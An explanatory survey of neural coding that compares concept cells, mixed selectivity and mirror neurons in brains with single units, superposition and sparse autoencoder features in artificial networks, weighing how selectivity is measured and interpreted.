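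The best-known unit was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with an average of 4.85 impulses between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and was nearly silent for most of the other pictures. It did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Reddy's thesis chapter on the same recordings, *Visual Representations in the Human MTL*, describes a second unit from that session, on the other side of the brain, that fired only for pictures of the two together. Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not report that the Aniston unit responded to her name, but they describe a unit in another patient that fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry", although these have no shape in common.

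To score consistency, Quian Quiroga and colleagues calculated the probability that a random picture of the person produces a larger response than a random picture of anything else (the "area under the ROC curve"). A unit with no preference scores 0.5. The Aniston unit scored 1.00, and the median for the 51 consistent units was 0.94. The test was slightly lenient, because the picture that qualified a unit for the test also counted towards its score. But a unit that responded to only one of seven pictures of a person, and responded to the other six no more than to pictures of anything else, would score only about 0.57.

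One recording is relevant to the error condition. A multi-unit fired for pictures of the Sydney Opera House and for the words "Sydney Opera". It also fired for the Bahá'í temple in Delhi, which the patient had mistakenly identified as the Opera House. The firing matched what the patient believed rather than what was on the screen, and the patient's statement gives a reason, independent of the firing, to call the response an error. However, this is one case, and the two buildings look alike, so the unit might have fired for the temple even if the patient had recognised it.

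### The sampling argument

Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. When the experimenters tested the Aniston neuron again the next day, it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used probability theory to estimate how many other, untested things such a cell would respond to.

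It is unlikely that each cell responds to exactly one thing. By one estimate an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects. If we take 20,000, a session with 88 pictures, each of a different thing, covers 88 / 20,000 = 0.44 per cent of them. If each cell responded to only one thing, the experimenters should have found 42 × 0.0044 = 0.18 responsive units among the 42 recorded in an average session, or about one every five or six sessions. They found an average of 7.9 per session. It is even less likely that only one cell responds to each thing. The two medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so if only one responded to Aniston, the chance of finding it among 42 would be 42 in a billion.

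Waydo and colleagues define sparseness, a, as the fraction of things to which a neuron responds. If every value of a from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron responds to r pictures out of S, then the probability density for a is

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, r) × aʳ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

with S − r as the last exponent, and C(S, r) as the number of ways to choose r pictures from S. For a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred, the density peaks at 1 per cent and its mean is 2/102, or about 2 per cent. In a world of 20,000 things, 1 per cent is 200. So a single clean response among a hundred pictures is poor evidence that a cell responds to only one thing.

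Waydo and colleagues extended the formula to whole sessions, including the units that never responded, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions in 11 patients. The mean estimate of a was 0.54 per cent, or 1.2 per cent with a looser definition of a response. The lower figure implies:

- Things per neuron: 0.0054 × 10,000 to 30,000, or roughly 50 to 150.
- Neurons per thing: 0.0054 × 1,000,000,000, or roughly 5 million.

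They also checked the model against the recordings. At this sparseness, a unit responds to none of the 88 pictures with probability (1 − 0.0054)⁸⁸ = 0.62, so 38 per cent of the 42 units, or 15.9, should respond to at least one. The observed number was 7.9, half the prediction. The number of pictures that drove at least one unit was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9), and Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good. The shortfall in responsive units probably arises because the model assumes that all cells are equally selective and all pictures independent. Several pictures of the same person in one session would produce this shortfall, and so would a mixture of fairly responsive and almost silent cells.

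The estimate of 50 to 150 things per neuron also depends on how many things the cells could respond to. Waydo and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may signal that something is recent or familiar, in which case the number might be a few hundred, limited to things that currently matter to the patient. If it were 185, a sparseness of 0.54 per cent would mean one thing per neuron, although millions of neurons would still respond to each thing. Both estimates are probably too high, because the patients saw mostly familiar things and because electrodes miss silent neurons, as they do in V1. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but experimenters usually identify only one to five.

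### Localist coding or sparse coding

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that grandmother cells remain biologically plausible. He distinguishes what a neuron represents from everything that activates it. In some models of reading, the unit for "dog" responds slightly to "dot" because the words share letters, but it still represents "dog". Similarly, a neuron could respond to several people but represent only the one that activates it most, and many neurons could represent the same person. Psychologists call this localist coding, as opposed to distributed coding, in which a unit has no meaning by itself. *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), a history of the grandmother cell, objects that showing that an idea is possible is too weak a test of it.

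Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, goes further and claims that localist coding is widespread. He counts a cell as localist if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" without reference to other cells. A localist unit can therefore respond to many things. For example, a unit for the letter T is active for every word that contains a T, but it still means T. By this standard V1 cells are localist too. Roy also cites an estimate that 40 per cent of cells in the medial temporal lobe explicitly represent things in this way. In the 2005 recordings, the share was close to 40 per cent of responsive units but only 5 per cent of all units.

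Roy's most striking evidence is an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues (2010). In each patient, they found four neurons that each responded to a different picture, then superimposed two of the pictures. The patient concentrated on one of them, the target, while a computer made one picture or the other clearer according to the neurons' firing rates. Patients brought up the target in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 per cent. Roy takes this to mean that the firing of an Aniston cell can be interpreted on its own. But the computer compared the firing of different neurons, and it only had to distinguish between two known pictures. A cell that responds to Aniston and 99 other things could be enough for that. Outside the experiment, if all 100 were equally likely, its firing would imply only a 1 per cent chance that the patient was looking at Aniston.

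Quian Quiroga calls these cells concept cells and considers them sparse, but not grandmother cells. The 2005 report already rejected the idea that each cell codes for only one thing. Some units responded to more than one person. Half an hour of testing also covers only a tiny share of possible pictures, and if each cell responded to just one picture, the experimenters probably would not have found it so quickly. No experiment could establish that a cell responds to nothing else, because nobody can show a patient everything.

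Quian Quiroga also points out that a single cell often responds to related things. A cell that fired for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda, another *Star Wars* character, which is consistent with a role in linking memories. A defender of grandmother cells can reply that the cell represents the broader concept "Jedi". Quian Quiroga regards that as a dispute about words. The problem is more serious if the defender chooses the concept after seeing the responses, because almost any list of responses can then be described as one concept. To be useful, the reply would have to predict which other characters activate the cell before anyone tests them.

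Sparse cells can also take part in a population code. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (2014), researchers could tell from the firing of such neurons which person a patient was seeing, but generally not which picture of that person. For *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier that used the activity of many units could recognise the category of pictures it had not been trained on.

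### Multimodal units in CLIP

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described similar units in CLIP, a network the company had trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with the Halle Berry neuron. Other units responded to particular public figures and, more weakly, to people associated with them. For example, the Donald Trump unit also responded to Mike Pence.

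Another unit responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. When Goh and colleagues put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, a classifier built on CLIP labelled it a piggy bank. Here the unit's error seems to have affected the classifier's output, whereas the patient's misidentification of the temple could not establish that the neuron had such an effect. But the dollar signs would also have changed the activity of other units, so the result does not show that this unit alone caused the mistake.

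### One unit on several measures

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin, Bowers and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units. The units came from AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and their responses were recorded for the 721,536 photographs the network had classified correctly. Of these, 1,241 showed Monarch butterflies. The table gives the results for one unit that seemed to specialise in them. The hit rate is the share of Monarch photographs that raised the unit's activity above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other photographs that did so.

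| Measure | Calculation | Result | Does it suggest a Monarch detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Monarchs among the 60 most active photographs: 59 / 60 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Selectivity index | Difference between the average responses to Monarchs and to the rest, divided by their sum | 0.92 | Yes |
| False-alarm rate, top-60 threshold | 1 / 720,295 | 0.0000014 | Yes |
| Hit rate, top-60 threshold | 59 / 1,241 | 0.05 | No |

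Some earlier researchers had called any unit with a precision above 0.75 an object detector. This unit easily meets that standard, but it misses 95 per cent of the Monarchs at that threshold and was inactive for 72 of them. A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but also more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate, which was 0.82. Over 99 per cent of the photographs above that threshold were still not Monarchs. This is possible because Monarchs are rare in the collection. A difference of 0.82 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 0.18, and 18 per cent of the other photographs is about 130,000. Gale and colleagues call the 99 per cent a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of alarms that are false, which depends on how common Monarchs are in the collection.

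A score of 0.92 on the selectivity index used in the tone example means that the unit's average response to Monarchs was 24 times its average response to everything else, largely because it was inactive for nearly 600,000 photographs. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in the next layer and found that 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the photographs that activated it most were most often of orangutans.

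The label "Monarch" may be wrong, and the unit may reliably detect a pattern that appears in only some pictures of Monarchs. Gale and colleagues accept something close to this. They found no unit in AlexNet's hidden layers that responded more to every member of a category than to anything else. Bowers and colleagues had found such units in small recurrent networks, which process words in sequence, but only when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once. Gale and colleagues note that the networks' difference in size might also explain the contrast. Whether selective units matter to a network's output is a separate question.

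Anyone who claims that a unit detects X should therefore report its hit rate and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, and the number of stimuli behind each. The Aniston unit had 7 hits out of 7 and 0 false alarms out of 80, if pictures of her with Brad Pitt count as "other". With only 80 stimuli, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean about 740 false alarms among 20,000 things.

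### A search in models of tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) extends the search to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner had the network predict four outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, from hospital emergency records. They measured how strongly each of its 2,304 units was associated with each diagnosis code. A unit's selectivity score for a code is that code's share of the unit's total association with all the codes. The highest score was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations, and the best combination of strength and selectivity was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective units but no grandmother cells.

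This kind of score depends on how many concepts the researchers test. A unit equally associated with every concept scores 0.04 if there are 24 concepts and 0.003 if there are 354. A follow-up study, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), tested 24 broad diagnoses and 354 narrower ones, and the scores formed two groups, higher for the broad diagnoses and lower for the narrower ones. It also replaced the original significance test, which relied on strong assumptions, with one that shuffles the patients' diagnoses and repeats the analysis. Fewer than 1 per cent of units passed. The leading concepts for intensive care were now mental disorders and depression instead of congenital malformations, although the version of TabPFN and the measure of association had also changed. Neither study reports hit rates or false-alarm rates for its units, so a doctor could not tell from the scores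 how often the "congenital malformations" unit is active for patients without such malformations.

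## Prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity: the population and the single cell

Concept cells don't respond to almost any pictures, whereas most neurons in motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, change their firing for nearly every arm movement. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner (1986) asked how such broadly responsive neurons could guide a precise reach. They recorded neurons in monkeys reaching from the centre of an imaginary cube towards its corners. Each neuron fired fastest for movements in its preferred direction, and gradually less as the movement turned away from it.

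### The population vector

The tuning curve of such a cell is roughly a cosine: rate = b + m cos(θ − p), where b is the baseline rate, m is the most the rate rises or falls from baseline, θ is the direction of movement and p is the preferred direction. In an invented example, four cells each have a baseline of 20 impulses a second and an m of 10, and the arm moves in a plane with θ = 30°.

| Preferred direction | 0° (right) | 90° (up) | 180° (left) | 270° (down) |
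|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 28.7 | 25 | 11.3 | 15 |
| Change from baseline | +8.7 | +5 | −8.7 | −5 |

Georgopoulos and colleagues drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the size of the change in its firing rate. They reversed the arrow if the rate had fallen, then added all the arrows together. Here the left cell's rate fell, so its arrow points right. The horizontal total is 8.7 + 8.7, about 17.3, and the vertical total is 5 + 5 = 10. An arrow 17.3 across and 10 up points at 30°, the direction of the movement. This sum is called the population vector, and in the monkeys it pointed close to the direction the arm moved.

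As with the tones, one cell's rate is ambiguous. The first cell fires at 28.7 for movements at both 30° and −30°. Its rate also barely changes with direction near its peak, where a 10° turn away from the peak lowers it by only 0.15. A larger population also reduces the effect of noise. If each cell's rate varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, the typical error is about 20° with four evenly spaced cells and 3° with 200. Noise that the cells share does not average out. The method also needs the cells' preferred directions to be evenly spread. Without the down cell, the arrow in the example would point at 16°.

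The population vector is a decoder, so its success does not show that the motor system uses movement direction. Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out in 1988 that cells whose firing depended only on how fast muscles shorten would produce the same result. A muscle's shortening speed is approximately a weighted sum of the hand's horizontal and vertical speeds, and when the hand moves at a constant speed, any such sum varies as a cosine of its direction. The cells would therefore have cosine tuning, and their population vector would match the direction of the arm's movement, even if nothing in the brain used direction as a variable.

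### Neurons that respond to combinations

The same description fits the cells in motor cortex, with a different preferred direction for each. Neurons in prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people and monkeys need for planning and following rules, are harder to describe. One cell's firing may depend on the picture an animal sees, the rule it is following and the movement it is about to make. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It is linear if the effects add up. For example, a cell might fire 10 more impulses for a certain object, 5 more under a certain rule, and 15 more for both. It is nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another, as when the object raises the firing rate only under that rule.

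Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, reanalysed recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw a different one, and waited again. What happened next depended on the task:

- In recognition, the monkey saw another sequence of two objects and had to release a bar if it matched the first.
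- In recall, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order.

The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks had 24 conditions in total. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task than in the recall task. Another responded mostly to A or D as the second object, but only in the recall task and only after C. An accurate label for this second neuron would have to include the objects, their order and the task.

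### Exclusive-or

Such a cell can be useful to the neurons that receive its signals, even though it looks like a nuisance to an experimenter. Suppose a monkey must respond to object C in recall and to object D in recognition, and otherwise do nothing. Cell A fires (1) for object C and is silent (0) for D. Cell B fires in recognition and is silent in recall. The monkey should respond when exactly one of the two cells is active, a rule called exclusive-or. Cell M is a nonlinear mixed cell that fires only for C in recognition.

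| Situation | A | B | M | Respond? | A + B − 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D in recall | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| C in recall | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| D in recognition | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| C in recognition | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

A linear readout multiplies each cell's activity by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. With only A and B, and weights a and b, it cannot do this task. The first row requires t to be at least 0. The next two rows require a and b each to exceed t, so a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t. But the last row requires a + b not to exceed t. If the readout also receives M, weights of 1, 1 and −2 on A, B and M, with a threshold of 0.5, give the right answer in every row. A linear mixed cell, with activity A + B, would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum.

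There are 16 ways to divide the four situations into "respond" and "do nothing". A linear readout of A and B can learn 14 of them, and adding M lets it learn all 16. A and B place the four situations at the corners of a square, and M lifts one corner out of the plane. This raises the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of axes needed to specify all the points, from two to three. A downstream neuron can then learn a new task by changing only its own weights.

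### Decoding after removing the obvious signal

Physiologists usually test whether a neuron is selective for the task by comparing its average response in recall with its average in recognition, but this comparison can miss information about the task. For example, a neuron might fire at 30 impulses a second for C in recognition and D in recall, and at 10 for the other two combinations. Its average is 20 in both tasks, so the test shows no selectivity. But if we can tell from other cells which object the monkey saw, we can tell the task from this cell's rate.

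Rigotti and colleagues removed selectivity for single variables from the whole population, one variable at a time. They added noise to every neuron's responses so that its average response no longer differed between values of the variable, while the differences between individual conditions remained. Decoders trained on the original data peaked at close to 100 per cent accuracy for the task and for both objects. Decoders trained on the altered data could still identify all three. Their accuracy for the task began at chance and rose as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember.

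Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons. To go beyond 237, Rigotti and colleagues made artificial neurons by relabelling the objects, so that a real neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became an artificial neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that the monkey's brain doesn't represent any object in a special way. They also had to combine neurons from different sessions as if they had recorded them together, but their checks suggested that this made little difference.

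Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality by extending the count of 16 to the task's 24 conditions, which can be divided into two groups in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways. They estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout could perform on trials it had not learned from, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. In the last delay, this estimate approached the maximum of 24 as they added relabelled neurons. It stayed below 8 for simulated cells that had equally noisy responses but each responded to only one variable. Adding more of these cells would not have raised it much, because a variable with two values adds one dimension and a variable with four values adds three, for a total of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 in this task.

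Dimensionality would also reach its maximum if each of the 24 conditions had its own grandmother cell. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out because the recorded cells typically responded in many conditions, and the most selective cells contributed little to the dimensionality.

### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

If downstream neurons need the extra dimensions, the monkeys should do worse when those dimensions are missing. The monkeys made enough mistakes to test this only in the recall task, for 121 neurons and 12 conditions. Dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Both objects were as easy to decode on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys answered wrongly even though their neurons carried the information they needed. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained after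 removing the linear part of the mixing but disappeared after removing the nonlinear part.

This connects a property of the code to behaviour, which most decoding studies do not do, but the connection is still a correlation. A monkey whose attention wandered might make more mistakes and also have more variable neurons, without one causing the other. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that variability from sources unrelated to the task may be responsible, and calculate that nonlinear mixed cells are more sensitive to it than cells that respond to one variable.

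Later studies differ on whether mixed selectivity weakens when animals make errors. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine a sample cue with a later test cue to know which way to turn, which is an exclusive-or problem. Cells in retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the correct combination when the mice turned the wrong way. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found no such drop in monkeys. The average score for nonlinear mixing in prefrontal cells was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. The score is an F ratio, which averages about 1 when there is no effect, so even on correct trials there was hardly any measurable mixing to lose. The null result is therefore weak evidence against Rigotti and colleagues.

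Another concern is that any network with haphazard connections may produce mixed selectivity. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated 1,000 randomly connected units, and 99.9 per cent showed mixed selectivity. Finding mixed cells is therefore little evidence of how a brain area came to be organised. However, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the selectivity in monkey prefrontal recordings, and that adding a form of learning improved the match.

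### Distinct types of neuron

If each neuron mixes variables at random, a plot of all the neurons' preferences should show no clusters. Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) did find clusters, which they report in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They trained rats on a task that combined judging odours with weighing up rewards, recorded from orbitofrontal cortex, and used a clustering algorithm to group the neurons by their responses. The response profile of each cluster matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. Neurons that send their fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, sustained a signal about only one of these variables.

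These neurons had looked mixed because a decision variable such as confidence depends on several of the experimenter's variables. A cell that tracks confidence will respond to the difficulty of the odour, the side the rat chose and whether the choice was correct. It will therefore show nonlinear mixed selectivity for those three variables, even though it is purely selective for confidence. Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on which variables the experimenter uses to describe it.

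Lorenzo Posani and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for distinct groups among more than 14,000 neurons from 43 areas of mouse cortex. Across the cortex, neurons in different areas had clearly different preferences. Within single areas, distinct groups were rare and mostly confined to sensory areas, while dimensionality was close to its maximum nearly everywhere. These results favour Rigotti's account as the general rule but allow for exceptions like the area Hirokawa recorded from. Stefano Fusi worked on both the Rigotti and Posani studies. The mice did a different task from Hirokawa's rats, and another task might reveal groups that this one did not.

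### Three features in two units

Researchers met a similar difficulty in artificial networks, where many units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for features in language models with probes that could use only a few units at a time. It found some units that each tracked a single feature, but other features seemed to be in superposition, represented by overlapping directions.

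For example, suppose the activities of two units have to represent three features of a text: whether it contains French, computer code or a recipe. The network gives the features directions 120° apart in the plane whose axes are the two activities, so that French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and a recipe is (−0.5, −0.87). To read out a feature, a later unit multiplies each activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

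If the text contains only French, the readouts are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, which are set to zero. If it contains French and code, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features appear at half strength. If all three are present, the activities cancel and nothing can be read. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features seldom occur together. If each occurs independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about 1 per cent of the texts with any of the features have more than one. With thousands of units, far more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, so each feature disturbs the others less than in this example.

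Polysemantic units can have causes other than superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. For example, two units can store two features along directions 45° above and below the first unit's axis. Each unit then responds to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own unit. No rotation can do this for three features in two units.

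### When the axes matter

In some parts of a network, we can rotate the axes without changing the network's behavior at all. If a layer's outputs only pass through weighted sums, we can rotate them and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. We then have no more reason to assign a meaning to a single coordinate than to any other direction.

The choice of axes matters, however, when the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. For example, the common function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call the units' axes a privileged basis (a basis is a choice of axes) because the nonlinearity encourages features to align with them during training. Features may not align, though, and superposition can still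 occur. Real neurons are similar in that each has its own threshold for firing, whereas the borders of a voxel depend on how the scanner happens to divide up the tissue.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features don't line up with units, perhaps a second network can find their directions. The idea comes from neuroscience: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace sparse autoencoders to the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field developed in 1996, which they had used to explain the receptive fields in V1. An SAE works as follows:

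1. Take a layer's activity on some input as a list of numbers, x.
2. Compute a much longer list of feature activities, f = g(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂), where W₁ is a table of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and g usually sets negative values to zero.
3. Reconstruct the original activity as a weighted sum, x̂ = W₂f + b₁. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the layer's activity, and *Methodological disaster zone* describes it as a candidate feature direction.
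4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), and repeat for many inputs.

The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes total feature activity, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. The researcher sets the strength of this second penalty with λ. Researchers also fix the length of the columns, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by combining tiny activities with huge weights. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly instead of penalizing total activity.

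Researchers interpret an SAE's features much as physiologists interpret neurons, by looking at what activates each one, but minimising the loss does not guarantee that the network uses those features. In the example with three features, French and code together gave the activity (0.5, 0.87). An SAE can reconstruct this with French = 1 and code = 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare fourth column, it can instead learn the direction (0.5, 0.87) as a single feature, for a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the extra feature for "code with French comments", although we built the example without one.

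The number of columns is also the researcher's choice. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment on a small language model with a 512-unit layer, the number of features varied from about 2,000 to about 100,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained further SAEs on the features of an SAE and found that many of them split into other features. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs twice on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights. Only about 30 per cent of the features appeared both times.

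Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite evidence that the larger subspaces the features occupy are reproducible even when the individual features aren't, so SAEs may be finding stable structure larger than a single feature. SAEs can also produce interpretable-looking features from networks with random weights, which raises a separate doubt about what such features show.

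### Back to single units

Researchers adopted SAEs because they believed single units were hopeless to interpret, but they had rarely compared the two fairly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fair comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. The model alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP spreads its input over a wide layer of units, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result. Arora and colleagues used the units in the wide layer, where the axes are privileged, instead of the compressed output used in earlier comparisons, where the axes are arbitrary.

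They tested the model on grammatical number, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to estimate how much each unit affected the choice of verb. They then set all but the units with the largest effects to their average activity and measured performance on 40 new pairs. A score they call faithfulness compares the result with the intact model. If the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the gap is 1 point with every unit at its average, then a group of units that keeps the gap at 3.7 has a faithfulness of (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the chosen units to their averages, which should eliminate the gap.

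| Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|
| Wide layer against compressed output | About 100 times fewer units needed |
| Wide layer against SAE features, older way of estimating effects | Units need a somewhat larger group |
| Wide layer against SAE features, newer way (RelP) | The gap closes |
| Group size for near-perfect scores on both tests, with RelP | About 200 units |

The model has 458,752 such units, so 200 is a very small group. Using the units also avoids the error an SAE leaves when it reconstructs the layer imperfectly, which nobody can interpret. But choosing between a singular and a plural verb is among the simplest and most common tasks a language model faces, and rarer features may be spread across more units. We can also know that a task needs only a few units without understanding what those units do.

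In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential units and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing one "say a capital" unit could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence about how the model uses the chosen units. But the other 234 also influenced the answer, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

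### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who had led the work on curve detectors and now works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, defended units more broadly in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that he and other researchers had misread the evidence for arbitrary packing. One standard example was a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it responds to pointed, V-shaped contours. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

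Cammarata made a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. In GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 units, compared with only 1.7 per cent that his team at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023.

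The increase from 1.7 to 90 per cent is less dramatic than it sounds, because "one main meaning" is a looser standard than the one behind the 1.7 per cent, which counted only units whose descriptions scored above 0.7 in the test that Bills and colleagues devised. Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the two figures directly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

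Nanda's objection is the "Jedi" problem from the dispute over concept cells. One of Cammarata's language units responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense to someone who has seen the list, but nobody would have predicted "do it yourself" from "iy" alone. The pointed-contour description is better because it implies that the unit will not respond to animals with blunter faces, and someone could test it on a hundred new pointed and rounded objects. A convincing audit would run such tests on a random sample of units and report how often the predictions failed.

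Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit, feature or population as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population can perform the same function without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few units are enough. The answer can differ between areas of one brain, and between a wide MLP layer and its compressed output one step later. Arora and colleagues similarly ask anyone who proposes a new method of extracting features to report how well the plain MLP units do on the same test.

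## Mirror neurons: one response pattern, several explanations

Cammarata and Nanda disagree about which inputs their units respond to, but what mirror neurons respond to is largely settled. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action, such as picking up a raisin, and when it sees someone else do so. The dispute is about "action understanding", their discoverers' psychological term for what the cells do.

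### Recordings from area F5

Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues, working in Parma, first reported mirror neurons in 1992. They were recording from F5, a part of the macaque's premotor cortex where neurons fire as the monkey grasps, holds or tears things. Some of these neurons also fired when an experimenter picked up food in front of the monkey.

Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) described the cells in detail in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, after recording from 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys grasped objects of different sizes, which require different grips, and then watched an experimenter grasp food, put it down or hand it to a colleague. The experimenter also mimed these actions with no object, used pliers instead of fingers, and waved or made threatening gestures.

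Ninety-two neurons, or 17 per cent of those recorded, fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched the experimenter act. Seeing food or a hand alone had no effect, and seeing mimed actions or actions done with tools had little or none. Of the 92 neurons, 51 responded to the sight of only one kind of action, most often grasping. Gallese and colleagues then compared the actions each neuron responded to when the monkey watched with those it responded to when the monkey acted.

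| Match between seen and performed action | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: same action, done in the same way (such as finger and thumb) | 29 | 31.5% |
| Broad: related but not identical | 56 | 60.9% |
| No clear relation | 7 | 7.6% |

The first two rows add up to 92 per cent, but many of these matches could occur by chance. Of the 92 neurons, 69 responded to the sight of a hand grasping, and 71 fired when the monkey itself grasped. If the two properties were unrelated, we would still expect 69/92 × 71/92, or 58 per cent, of the neurons to have both and count as at least a broad match. The 29 strict matches are better evidence of a link, because the type of grip has to agree as well.

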